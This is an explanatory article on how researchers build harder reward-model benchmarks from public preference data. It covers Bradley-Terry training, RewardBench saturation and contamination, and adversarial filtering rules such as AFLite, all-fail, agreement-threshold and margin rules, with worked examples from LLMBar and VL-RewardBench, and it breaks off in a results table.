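# Harder Reward-Model Benchmarks Made from Public Preference Data: Adversarial Filtering, Contamination and Coverage

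## What is a preference benchmark, and why did researchers want harder ones?

A preference benchmark tests models that grade other models' answers. Each item is a preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one labelled better (the chosen answer) and one labelled worse (the rejected answer). The model under test gets the item right if it ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. Developers use grading models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the grading model scores a language model's answers and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. If the grading model gives high scores to bad answers, the chatbot learns to produce them.

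The first widely used benchmark of this kind appeared in March 2024. Like most later ones, it consisted largely of material that other researchers had already published. By the end of that year the best models had nearly reached the maximum score, and researchers looked for harder pairs. One way to get them is to take a large public collection and keep only the pairs that existing models get wrong. How informative the resulting test is depends on the pairs that remain, their labels, and what the tested models saw in training.

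### A pair, a reward model and a judge

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the largest number in a list. The chosen answer starts from the first number in the list, goes through the rest, and keeps whichever number is larger. The rejected answer is identical except that it starts from zero. Both functions work on the list 3, 8, 5, but on −4, −2, −7 the rejected one returns 0, which is not in the list. This example is invented, but it follows a common pattern in real benchmarks. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes code items in which the correct program and the buggy one differ by only one or two tokens.

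A reward model takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, meant to reflect how good people would find that answer. Developers usually make one by taking an existing language model and adding a small output layer that produces a score instead of predicting the next word. A judge is a general language model (or a vision-language model, if the prompts contain images) instructed to say which of two answers is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces a well-known set of these instructions from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. They tell the judge to compare the answers, give a brief explanation, ignore the answers' order and length, and finish with a verdict for one side or a tie. They mention order because a judge processes both answers at once and may favour one position. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it cannot have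 this problem.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models learn from preference pairs through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Let *a* be the score of the chosen answer and *b* the score of the rejected one. The formula gives the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer as

P = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

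Dividing top and bottom by e^a turns this into

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is −log P, or log(1 + e^(b − a)), and training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected answer scores 0.5, the model assigns the chosen answer a probability of about 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

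The second form of the formula uses only the difference between the two scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probability unchanged, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same probability as 2.0 and 0.5. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair share a prompt and the constant cancels. Training therefore doesn't fix what a score of 2.0 means by itself, or make a 2.0 on a poem comparable with a 2.0 on a proof. This makes it natural for a benchmark to compare two answers to the same prompt and ignore the raw numbers.

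The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are, so it can hide large changes in a model. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected labels on 30% of the training pairs in four public datasets. Most of the resulting reward models kept more than 90% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs, but they became less confident, giving the chosen answers probabilities closer to one half.

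### Where public preference data come from

The most direct way to learn which answer people prefer is to pay them to choose. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (April 2022; HH stands for helpful and harmless) holds crowd-workers' choices between answers from language models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent, carefully collected NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 pairs of answers. Two vendors recruited and managed its more than 6,400 annotators, who came from 77 countries and regions. Three to five people compared the answers in each pair, and the pairs about code went to people with software engineering experience.

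Other collections use choices made by unpaid users. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site from the research group LMSYS, ask two models the same question and vote for the answer they prefer. LMSYS has published many of these votes. Stanford Human Preferences pairs replies that people wrote under the same Reddit post and uses readers' votes as the label.

Labels can also come from a model, which is far cheaper. UltraFeedback (October 2023) and Nectar (November 2023) both used GPT-4 as the annotator. Wang and colleagues object that such data can only be as good as GPT-4's judgement, and that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Later collections, such as Skywork-Preference (October 2024), combine selected earlier datasets, some labelled by humans and some by models. The same pair can therefore appear in several datasets with different names.

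Human labels are also imperfect. Shen and colleagues cite one earlier study in which annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time on general instructions, and another in which they agreed 76% of the time on summaries. If people disagree on about a quarter of the pairs, no model can score near 100%, and a higher score may only mean that the model better fits the habits of one group of annotators.

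### RewardBench and how it filled up

Before 2024, developers typically tested a new reward model on held-out portions of these same datasets. Lambert and colleagues thought this inadequate because disagreement among annotators capped accuracy on the older test sets at 60% to 70%, and newer datasets such as UltraFeedback had no test sets. They built RewardBench, mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. They chose pairs of answers in which one is worse for a reason someone can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact.

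RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in 23 subsets, which come from eight source datasets. The subsets fall into four categories:

| Category | Pairs | Typical contrast between chosen and rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | An answer from a strong model against one from a much weaker model |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A sound answer against one that looks good but misses the request |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer, or a helpful answer against a needless refusal |
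| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a version with an error |

Very little of this was newly written. The Chat pairs, for instance, reuse prompts and answers from two existing chatbot evaluations, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. In one subset, the chosen answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a small early model. In another, the chosen answer had earlier been rated 10 and the rejected answer 1. People then verified the labels. Reusing existing data was a quick way to cover a wide range of material. Ai2's launch announcement, *RewardBench* (2024), reported results for more than 30 reward models.

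Scores rose quickly. In the June 2024 version of the paper, the best model, ArmoRM, scored 89.0. That figure includes a fifth group of older test sets at half weight, and without it the four category scores average 90.8. The table below follows the leading models from then on, using scores that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compiled. The dates in the two middle rows are the release dates of the models' training data. The last two columns show scores on two newer benchmarks: RewardBench 2, Ai2's successor to the original, and RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and for the influence of style.

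| Date | Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.4 | 66.5 | 69.2 |
| October 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 |
| December 2024 | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 |

A model that scores 97.8% gets about 66 of the 2,985 pairs wrong. Pairs that every good model gets right don't help distinguish those models, so the ranking at the top depends on a few dozen pairs, some of which may be mislabeled.

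Sampling error makes this worse. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score anyone has observed. They start from the standard error of an accuracy *s* on *n* items, √(s(1 − s)/n). For a model at 95% on 2,985 pairs, this is 0.4 percentage points, and two such models must differ by about 1.1 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The October and December 2024 leaders in the table differ by 0.8 points. This calculation is rough, because both models answer the same pairs and a test that compares their answers pair by pair could detect a smaller gap. However, Akhtar and colleagues use a far more cautious rule, replacing *n* with its square root to keep very large benchmarks from dominating their analysis, and this would raise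 the required gap to about eight points. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied, 29 showed high or very high saturation.

Evidence from 2024 suggests that reward models saturated RewardBench without mastering the task. Between June and October, the leading score on RewardBench rose by four points while the corresponding score on RM-Bench fell slightly. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern across 31 open reward models. Once a model had passed roughly 80 on RewardBench, further gains there could come with better, worse or unchanged results on other benchmarks. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Their own 2025 models improved on every benchmark at once, so a high RewardBench score can accompany real progress but isn't enough to establish it.

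By May 2025, Wang and colleagues had concluded that RewardBench was no longer relevant for the strongest reward models, citing saturation and accidental clues to the right answer in some of its pairs. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench as close to saturation but reports results on it because it is still the most widely used test of its kind.

Newer tests are harder partly because of their format. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. But most of its items have one chosen answer and three rejected ones, so guessing gives 25%. A model that wins each single comparison 93% of the time, with independent errors, would beat all three rejected answers only 80% of the time. A good part of the 20-point drop could therefore come from the format, even if no single comparison is harder.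 Researchers who want harder pairs, rather than more answers per prompt, have to find or write them.

### Filtering, contamination and the common pool

Adversarial filtering means selecting test items because one or more chosen models fail on them. The builder runs these filter models over a source pool, which is an existing collection of preference data, and keeps only the pairs they get wrong, perhaps after a human check. If a filter model scores 90% on a pool of 10,000 pairs, this leaves 1,000 pairs, on which the same model necessarily scores zero. Unlike writing trick questions, this method creates no new items, so all the difficulty comes from the pool, along with any labelling mistakes it contained.

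Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in the training data of a model under test. A contaminated model may get a pair right because it has seen the pair before, so its score overstates how well it would do on new pairs. Contamination can be unintentional. Skywork's developers, for example, removed 4,957 pairs from their training data after finding that they overlapped with RewardBench prompts, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Keeping a test set private helps prevent direct copying, but it may do less to keep a benchmark useful. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private.

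Public data is attractive mostly because it saves money. A builder who reuses a published collection gets prompts, answers and labels at almost no cost, whereas the NVIDIA team needed thousands of annotators. Reuse is the norm. Malik and colleagues compared eight earlier reward-model evaluations and found only one that used previously unreleased prompts. For their own benchmark, they obtained mostly unreleased questions from real chatbot users. They argue that without new prompts, any claim that a benchmark predicts later performance is open to the suspicion of contamination.

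Developers of reward models like free data for the same reason. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, and the model that reached 97.8% on RewardBench was trained on that collection. A benchmark builder who now uses public preference data is therefore likely to draw on sources already used to train a leading reward model, though this doesn't prove that the model's training data included RewardBench's test pairs.

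Filtering may not avoid the problem. To build their training set, Liu and colleagues found the pairs their current reward model got wrong, searched the public pool for similar ones, had language models label them, and added the results to the next round of training. An adversarial filter similarly selects pairs on which a reward model fails, often from the same public data.

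## How does an adversarial filter choose which pairs to keep?

Most published adversarial filters combine several models, run each model more than once on the same pair, or consider how strongly a model preferred one answer, rather than just collecting one model's errors. These details matter because two common rules keep completely different pairs from the same pool, even with the same filter models.

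### From SWAG to AFLite

Adversarial filtering got its name in research on commonsense reasoning. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) is a multiple-choice test in which a model reads the start of a video caption and picks the real ending from four. A model may do well without understanding the scene if the wrong endings differ from the real ones in length or word choice. To remove such clues, Zellers and colleagues had a language model write 1,023 wrong endings for each caption, then filtered them over many rounds. In each round, they split the captions at random, trained a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones, and applied it to the other 20%. They then replaced wrong endings that the classifier easily rejected with ones it rated more likely to be real. Over these rounds, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

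The classifier used only stylistic features, such as length and very common words, because style shouldn't reveal what happens next in a video. People then checked the questions and could answer 88% of them correctly, while the best models of the time stayed below 60%. *HellaSwag* (2019) follows the same procedure, including a final check in which people remove generated endings that seem realistic.

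This method needs a large supply of wrong answers, and it retrains its classifier in every cycle. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced a cheaper algorithm called AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which only removes items. Their test consists of sentences with a blank that refers to one of two people or things. They applied AFLite to it as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on 6,000 of the 53,000 problems and discard those 6,000. Use the model to convert each remaining problem into a list of numbers, its representation.
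2. Pick 10,000 problems at random and train a linear classifier to predict the right answer from the representation. Record its predictions on all the other problems. Do this 64 times, with a new random pick each time.
3. Give each problem a predictability score, which is the share of its recorded predictions that were right.
4. Remove the 500 problems with the highest scores, but only those that score at least 0.75.
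5. Return to step 2 with the problems that are left. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500 problems or fewer than 10,000 remain.

In the first round, each random pick leaves out about 37,000 of the 47,000 problems, so a typical problem gets about 50 predictions. AFLite can remove the problem only if at least 38 of them are correct. The procedure left 12,282 problems. In one problem that it flagged, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak. A classifier can match the negative word "weak" to the less flattering half of the sentence without using any knowledge of climbing.

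*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) later explained that AFLite approximates a search through all subsets above a minimum size for the one on which classifiers using a given representation do worst on unseen items. There are far too many subsets to try, but the paper proves that the classifiers' expected accuracy on a subset equals a sum with one term per item, each proportional to that item's predictability. Removing the most predictable items first is therefore a reasonable shortcut, though it may miss the best subset.

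In SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, AFLite cut the 550,000 training items to 182,000. Accuracy on the filtered data fell from 92% to 62%. The researchers wanted to remove shortcuts as well as make the test harder, so they also trained models on the filtered data and tested them on other data. Accuracy rose from 28% to 46% on one set of problems with misleadingly similar wording, but results on some other tests got slightly worse.

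Both of these projects filtered the data before dividing it into training and test sets. A benchmark builder may want to filter only the test items. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted AFLite for this purpose in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They ran the usual rounds on the training data and, in each round, applied the same weak classifiers to the test items. They never trained the classifiers on test items. They also set no limit, such as 500, on how many test items a round could remove, so each round removed every test item above the threshold. With most filter models, the first round removed more than half of the test items.

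AFLite removes an item when simple classifiers trained on the rest of the dataset can predict its label. Builders of filters for preference pairs usually skip this training. They run existing reward models or judges on every pair and count the verdicts.

### Getting one verdict from a judge

One comparison per pair is enough for a reward model, but a judge's verdict can depend on the order of the answers, so builders run each pair through the judge several times and vary the order.

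Papers handle the order of the two answers in different ways. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of vision-language judges, ran each filter model three times per pair, randomized the answer order each time, and took the majority verdict. All three runs use the same order a quarter of the time, so this doesn't guarantee that a model sees both orders. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) ran each judge once in each order and counted both verdicts. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard to measure robustness to order, counting a judge as right only if it picked the better answer both times.

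A judge that always picks the answer it sees first is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it fails every pair under the both-orders standard. Under a majority vote over three random orders, it passes about half the pairs. Which half depends only on the random orders, so its vote contains no information about difficulty.

Majority voting is better at dealing with verdicts that vary from run to run, but it makes a judge's usual verdict more stable whether or not that verdict is right. Suppose a judge's runs are independent. If it prefers the chosen answer 70% of the time on some pair, a majority of three runs will prefer it 78% of the time. If it prefers the chosen answer only 40% of the time, the majority will prefer it 35% of the time.

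### The all-fail rule

Suppose that *m* filter models give one verdict each on a pair, and that *k* of them prefer the chosen answer. The all-fail rule keeps the pair if every filter model misjudges it:

k = 0.

Li, Wei and colleagues used this rule with four small vision-language models. With a single filter model, it amounts to keeping that model's errors.

*VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to questions, before there were any answers to compare. A small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, tried each question without its image and then with it. The filter removed questions the model got right without the image, because they were poor tests of vision, and questions it got right with the image, because they were too easy. This left 6,715 of the 16,550 questions.

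A much looser version keeps a pair if at least one filter model fails, or k < m. Li, Liu and colleagues used it to select 245 hard items from their own test, with seven judges as filter models. They then evaluated the same seven judges on those items, which they acknowledged is circular. For a comparison that didn't depend on the judges' errors, they also created 139 hard items by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite both answers to make them harder to tell apart. This second set still isn't completely independent of the judges, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the seven.

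### The agreement-threshold rule

The agreement-threshold rule drops pairs on which nearly all the judges agree. If *t* is the threshold, it keeps a pair when

max(k, m − k) < t × m.

The left side is the number of votes for the more popular answer. When judges vote more than once, *m* and *k* count verdicts instead of models. Hu and colleagues had nine judges compare each pair in both orders, which gave 18 verdicts. They set the threshold at 90%, so they dropped a pair if at least 17 verdicts agreed and kept it otherwise.

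This rule doesn't require knowing which answer is better, because swapping the labels swaps *k* and *m* − *k* and leaves the maximum unchanged. Hu and colleagues could therefore filter their image-generation and editing pairs first, then pay human annotators $85 an hour to compare the pairs that divided the judges.

The drawback is that the rule also drops a pair when all the judges prefer the worse answer. Hu and colleagues call the discarded pairs easy, which is probably true of most of them but not of those every judge gets wrong. They acknowledge that filtering could introduce bias, but argue that a varied panel and a high threshold limit the filtering to nearly trivial cases. The all-fail rule keeps a pair only when every judge gets it wrong, so the two rules can never keep the same pair if they use the same verdicts.

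### The margin rule

Counting votes ignores how far apart the scores are. With *a* and *b* again standing for the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, the margin rule keeps a pair if

a − b < δ,

where δ is a cutoff set by the builder. If δ is zero, the rule keeps the model's errors, apart from exact ties. A positive δ adds pairs that the model gets right by a small amount. At a margin of 0.5, for instance, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chosen answer a probability of only 0.62.

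The same cutoff can be strict for one model and lenient for another. The less confident models that Shen and colleagues trained on swapped labels would have smaller margins, so a fixed δ would keep more pairs. A builder who combines several reward models should first put their scores on a common scale or rank the pairs by margin within each model.

What a margin means also depends on where the scores come from. In many datasets, the labels come from ratings, and the higher-rated answer becomes the chosen one. The margin between those ratings can't be negative, and a small one may just mean that there is little reason to prefer either answer. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) ranks the pairs in UltraFeedback by this margin and treats those with the smallest margins as difficult. Its examples of difficult pairs include one in which both answers got 7 out of 10 and another in which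 both got 8. A separate reward model's margin can be negative, and if people chose the label, a negative margin means that the model scored the answer they rejected higher.

Builders have set the cutoff for a small rating gap in several ways. Lambert and colleagues built one of the original RewardBench's harder subsets by pairing answers rated 7 or 8 with answers rated 5 or 6. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' action sequences, includes both hard pairs, whose median judge scores differ by one point, and easy pairs, whose median scores differ by two or more.

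In *F²DR*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for AI search systems and dropped pairs with large score gaps as too easy. They also dropped pairs with very small gaps as genuine ties, because human annotators couldn't tell which answer was better either. For training data, it may be better to keep the pairs with large gaps. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires a minimum margin and then takes up to four pairs with the largest margins for each instruction, because the goal is to give the model clear examples to learn from.

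### The three rules on eight pairs

The table below applies the rules to eight invented pairs. The filter models are four reward models, A to D, with scores on a common scale. Their columns show margins, and a positive margin is a vote for the chosen answer. The agreement threshold is 90%, so with four votes the agreement rule drops unanimous pairs and keeps all others. The margin rule uses the average margin and a cutoff of 0.5.

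| Pair | A | B | C | D | Votes for chosen (k) | Average margin | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4 | 2.4 | None |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.3 | Margin |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 3 | 1.1 | Agreement |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 | Agreement, margin |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.0 | Agreement |
| 6 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.5 | Agreement, margin |
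| 7 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | All-fail, margin |
| 8 | −2.0 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 | 0 | −1.9 | All-fail, margin |

The all-fail rule keeps pairs 7 and 8, the agreement-threshold rule keeps 3 to 6, and the margin rule keeps 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8. They agree only on pair 1, which all three drop. Neither voting rule keeps pair 2 because all four models get it right, but their small margins suggest that a slightly different model might get it wrong. The votes on pair 5 are evenly split, but the margin rule drops it because C and D are so confident that the average margin is well above the cutoff.

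The filter models' own scores change too. On all eight pairs, A gets three right, B gets four, and C and D get five each. The all-fail subset can't separate them, because each scores zero. On the agreement subset, their accuracies are 25%, 50%, 75% and 75%. The order stays the same and the gaps widen because removing a unanimous pair takes either one correct answer or one error from every filter model. This isn't guaranteed for models outside the panel, or under a rule that drops pairs with a few dissenting votes.

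A filter can also select pairs on which models disagree, rather than pairs that produce errors or narrow margins. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compares two reward models at a time and selects the pairs on which their margins differ most. For C and D in the table, it would choose pair 3, where C's margin is 2.2 and D's is −0.2. When two models prefer opposite answers and one answer is truly better, exactly one model is right, so a human verdict on the pair helps to rank the models.

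### Weak or strong filter models, one or many

Filtering with a stronger model produces a harder test. Before Phang and colleagues filtered MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, most of their models scored between 80% and 90%. After they filtered it with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering, and the remaining items included more that human annotators disagreed on.

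Despite this, Li, Wei and colleagues chose small models. They argued that a test made of the best models' failures could soon become obsolete, and that one model's failures may reflect its own peculiarities. They reasoned that if several small models fail on the same pair, the cause is more likely to be a difficulty that vision-language models share. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) partly supports this. It uses three small models to sort pairs into easy, medium and hard, and finds that the hard pairs are also harder for models not used in the sorting. It then keeps mainly medium pairs, because a test that is too hard also does little to distinguish models.

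Small models take little compute to run over a large pool, but they may be close to guessing. If four filter models guess independently, they will all be wrong on about one pair in sixteen, so a rule that keeps only the pairs all four get wrong would keep about 625 random pairs from a pool of 10,000. A builder can check for this by first measuring each model's accuracy on the whole pool.

One reason to filter with many models is that filtering with one can make equally good models score differently. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that a new model can do well on the examples one filter model got wrong by making different errors rather than fewer. Suppose the filter model gets 80% of 10,000 pairs right. The filter keeps the other 2,000, on which that model scores zero. A second model that is also 80% accurate,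 but whose errors are unrelated, scores about 80% on those 2,000 pairs, even though the two models are equally good on the full pool.

Under the all-fail rule, adding filter models shrinks the subset more when their errors overlap less. If four models are each 80% accurate and make unrelated errors, the rule keeps about 16 of the 10,000 pairs. If they all fail on the same pairs, it keeps 2,000. Under the agreement-threshold rule, by contrast, a more varied panel tends to keep more pairs because its models disagree more often. Hu and colleagues' panel ranged from a small open Gemma model to GPT-5.

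### Choosing by features, or writing new answers

Benchmark builders can also look for pairs they expect to be misleading. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *RubricBench* from existing preference benchmarks, including HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2. In some of the pairs they kept, the rejected answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, better formatted, or more confident in tone. They also selected for complicated instructions and for cases where judges' written reasoning contained several errors. Selecting by length or formatting doesn't depend on a particular filter model, but it finds only weaknesses the builders already suspect. Le Bras and colleagues had already made this objection to hand-designed methods of removing bias, and offered AFLite as a way to find patterns that people miss.

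These methods can only select pairs already in the pool, so if few of its rejected answers are both wrong and attractive, a filter can't produce more. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) wrote *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, which introduces LLMBar, a benchmark for which they created such answers. In its largest adversarial part, they took an instruction and found a similar but different one. The chosen answer came from a fairly weak model following the original instruction. The rejected answer was a more polished response to the other instruction, so it looked better but did the wrong task.

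They filtered the pairs afterwards with four ChatGPT-based judges, which compared each pair in both orders. They dropped a pair if at least five of the eight verdicts were right, then checked and edited the rest by hand. This produced 319 adversarial pairs, all of which went into RewardBench's Chat Hard category, so more than two thirds of that category had already been through an adversarial filter.

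Writing new answers lets the builder control why one is worse, and the text is new when the benchmark appears. But the model that writes the bad answers may have an advantage in judging them. Zeng and colleagues raised this concern about 47 pairs whose rejected answers came from GPT-4. Li, Liu and colleagues checked for this advantage in their own test, where GPT-4o had written all the flawed answers, and found that GPT-4o ranked sixth out of seven judges.

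## What happened when filters were run on real preference data?

RewardBench's Chat Hard category was an early hard set of preference pairs. Lambert and colleagues took all 456 pairs from existing work, using all 419 pairs in LLMBar and 37 from MT-Bench. Only 319 of the 456 had been through an adversarial filter, so the scores on the category's parts give a first idea of how models perform on filtered pairs.

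### What Chat Hard contains

For each of the six parts of Chat Hard, the table below gives the accuracy of three of the models that Lambert and colleagues tested. ArmoRM was the best reward model in June 2024. Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest chat models of the time, was tested as a judge. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat is a chat model with only half a billion parameters. Its score for an answer depends on how much more probable it makes the answer than a reference model does.

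| Part | Pairs | Source of the rejected answer | ArmoRM | Claude 3 Opus | Qwen1.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | A model's answer with a rating of 5 or 6 (the chosen one has 7 or 8) | 86.5 | 78.4 | 45.9 |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | An existing preference dataset, with edits by hand | 93.0 | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | A dataset's answer to a similar instruction | 67.9 | 32.8 | 75.4 |
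| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction by GPT-4 | 77.2 | 55.4 | 65.2 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's attempt at an answer that looks right but doesn't help | 66.0 | 76.6 | 48.9 |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | LLMBar's authors | 69.6 | 54.3 | 60.9 |
| All | 456 | | 76.8 | 60.3 | 62.9 |

Zeng and colleagues drew the Natural pairs at random from two public collections, then discarded or rewrote the many that had no objectively better answer. For example, one instruction asked for an inversion of the sentence "The trees were covered with snow." One answer negated the sentence, the other said the snow was covered with trees, and the second was marked as preferred in the dataset. Zeng and colleagues reworded the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and changed the second answer to "Covered with snow were the trees."

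In one Neighbor pair, the instruction is to calculate the surface area of a cube with side 4. The rejected answer responds to a question about how to calculate a cube's surface area in general, so it explains the formula but never gives the number. For GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction. In one case, it changed a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" into one about the usual idiom, "bigger fish to fry."

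GPT-4 was less successful at writing bad answers directly, and most of its attempts for the GPTOut pairs were either correct or obviously useless. In one pair that was kept, the user asks for a nickname and GPT-4 suggests "Nickname". The Manual pairs include a question about what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The chosen answer says in one sentence that there was an independence referendum, while the rejected one is a long paragraph about the region that doesn't mention the vote.

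Zeng and colleagues edited these pairs after the ChatGPT judges had filtered them, so the judges sometimes voted on a different pair from the one in the benchmark. In the cube example, the chosen answer was originally 144, which is wrong, so the judges had some reason to vote against it. Zeng and colleagues then corrected it to 96.

Models that were not used for filtering also did much worse on the filtered pairs. With a plain prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.5% on the Natural pairs to 73.1% on the adversarial ones, and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's fell from 77.0% to 32.6%. Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation, since two experts agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs.

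Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat does little better than guessing on the unfiltered parts, yet it beats Claude 3 Opus by more than 40 points on the Neighbor pairs and by 2.6 points on Chat Hard as a whole. It is unlikely to understand instructions better than Opus does. A scoring method that happens to favour short, plain answers would do well on pairs whose rejected answers were chosen because they look polished. Chat Hard seems to measure resistance to polished but inferior answers at least as much as general skill at judging.

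These results can't show the effect of filtering alone, because the adversarial pairs also differ from the Natural ones in how their answers were produced. Measuring that effect requires comparing filtered pairs with random pairs from the same pool.

### VL-RewardBench, from 100,000 pairs to 1,250

VL-RewardBench, the test of vision-language judges whose all-fail rule the previous section described, provides this comparison. Li, Wei and colleagues built most of it from five public preference datasets:

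- **WildVision** contains the votes of visitors to an online demo. They used 6,484 English pairs.
- **VLFeedback** has labels from GPT-4V. They used only the 681 pairs that people had verified.
- **POVID** makes rejected answers by inserting errors into accurate descriptions of images.
- **RLAIF-V** has models grade how faithful each answer is to the image.
- **RLHF-V** has human labels.

The first two cover general questions about images. The other three concern hallucination, in which a model describes things that the image doesn't show. Li, Wei and colleagues used all the pairs from these three. In slides about the benchmark, they put the total at about 100,000 pairs, so more than nine in ten came from the hallucination datasets.

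The four filter models were Qwen2-VL-7B and three versions of LLaVA, each with about seven billion parameters. All four failed on 3,785 pairs, just under 4% of the pool. That count alone is weak evidence that these pairs are hard, because four models with unrelated errors and only 56% accuracy each would all fail on about as many pairs by chance.

Three authors then checked the 3,785 pairs, and two more reviewed the results. They kept 932, about a quarter, and discarded the rest for reasons such as wrong labels and purely stylistic differences. Checking took about 65 seconds per pair. At that speed, one person would need about 68 hours for the 3,785 pairs and 1,800 hours for the entire pool. The filter therefore left few enough pairs for a handful of graduate students to check them all by hand.

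Li, Wei and colleagues made the benchmark's 318 reasoning pairs differently. They started with 3,114 questions from MMMU-Pro and MathVerse, two tests that come with correct answers but no preference pairs, and had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer them. To keep length from giving away the better answer, the researchers paired only answers whose word counts differed by less than 10%, which left 1,204 pairs. GPT-4o drafted a label for each pair, and people checked it against the known answer, dropping pairs in which both answers were wrong. The researchers didn't use the small models to filter these pairs, so a quarter of VL-RewardBench isn't adversarially filtered.

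### How much harder the filtered pairs are

Li, Wei and colleagues also tested models on randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks, to check that the benchmark was hard because of how they selected pairs rather than because of its topics. Gemini models scored above 95% on the random pairs. On the benchmark itself, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 67.2% of all pairs right, and its macro average, which gives the three categories equal weight, was 62.5%. The researchers recommend the macro average because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the test.

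Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the 932 filtered pairs works out to about 68%, so its error rate is more than six times as high as on random pairs. Gemini wasn't a filter model, so the filter didn't choose these pairs based on Gemini's errors. The filter also made the test more efficient, because a random sample would need nearly 6,000 pairs to contain as many of Gemini's errors.

The filter isn't the only reason the benchmark is hard, though. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 64.2% on the reasoning pairs, which didn't go through the filter. Carefully pairing answers from strong models seems to have made those pairs hard enough without it.

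The table below shows accuracy by category. The first four rows come from Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), the next two from *MSRL* (2026), and the last from *Learning What Matters* (2026).

| Model | General (filtered) | Hallucination (filtered) | Reasoning (not filtered) | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 35.6 | 25.9 | 59.9 | 40.4 |
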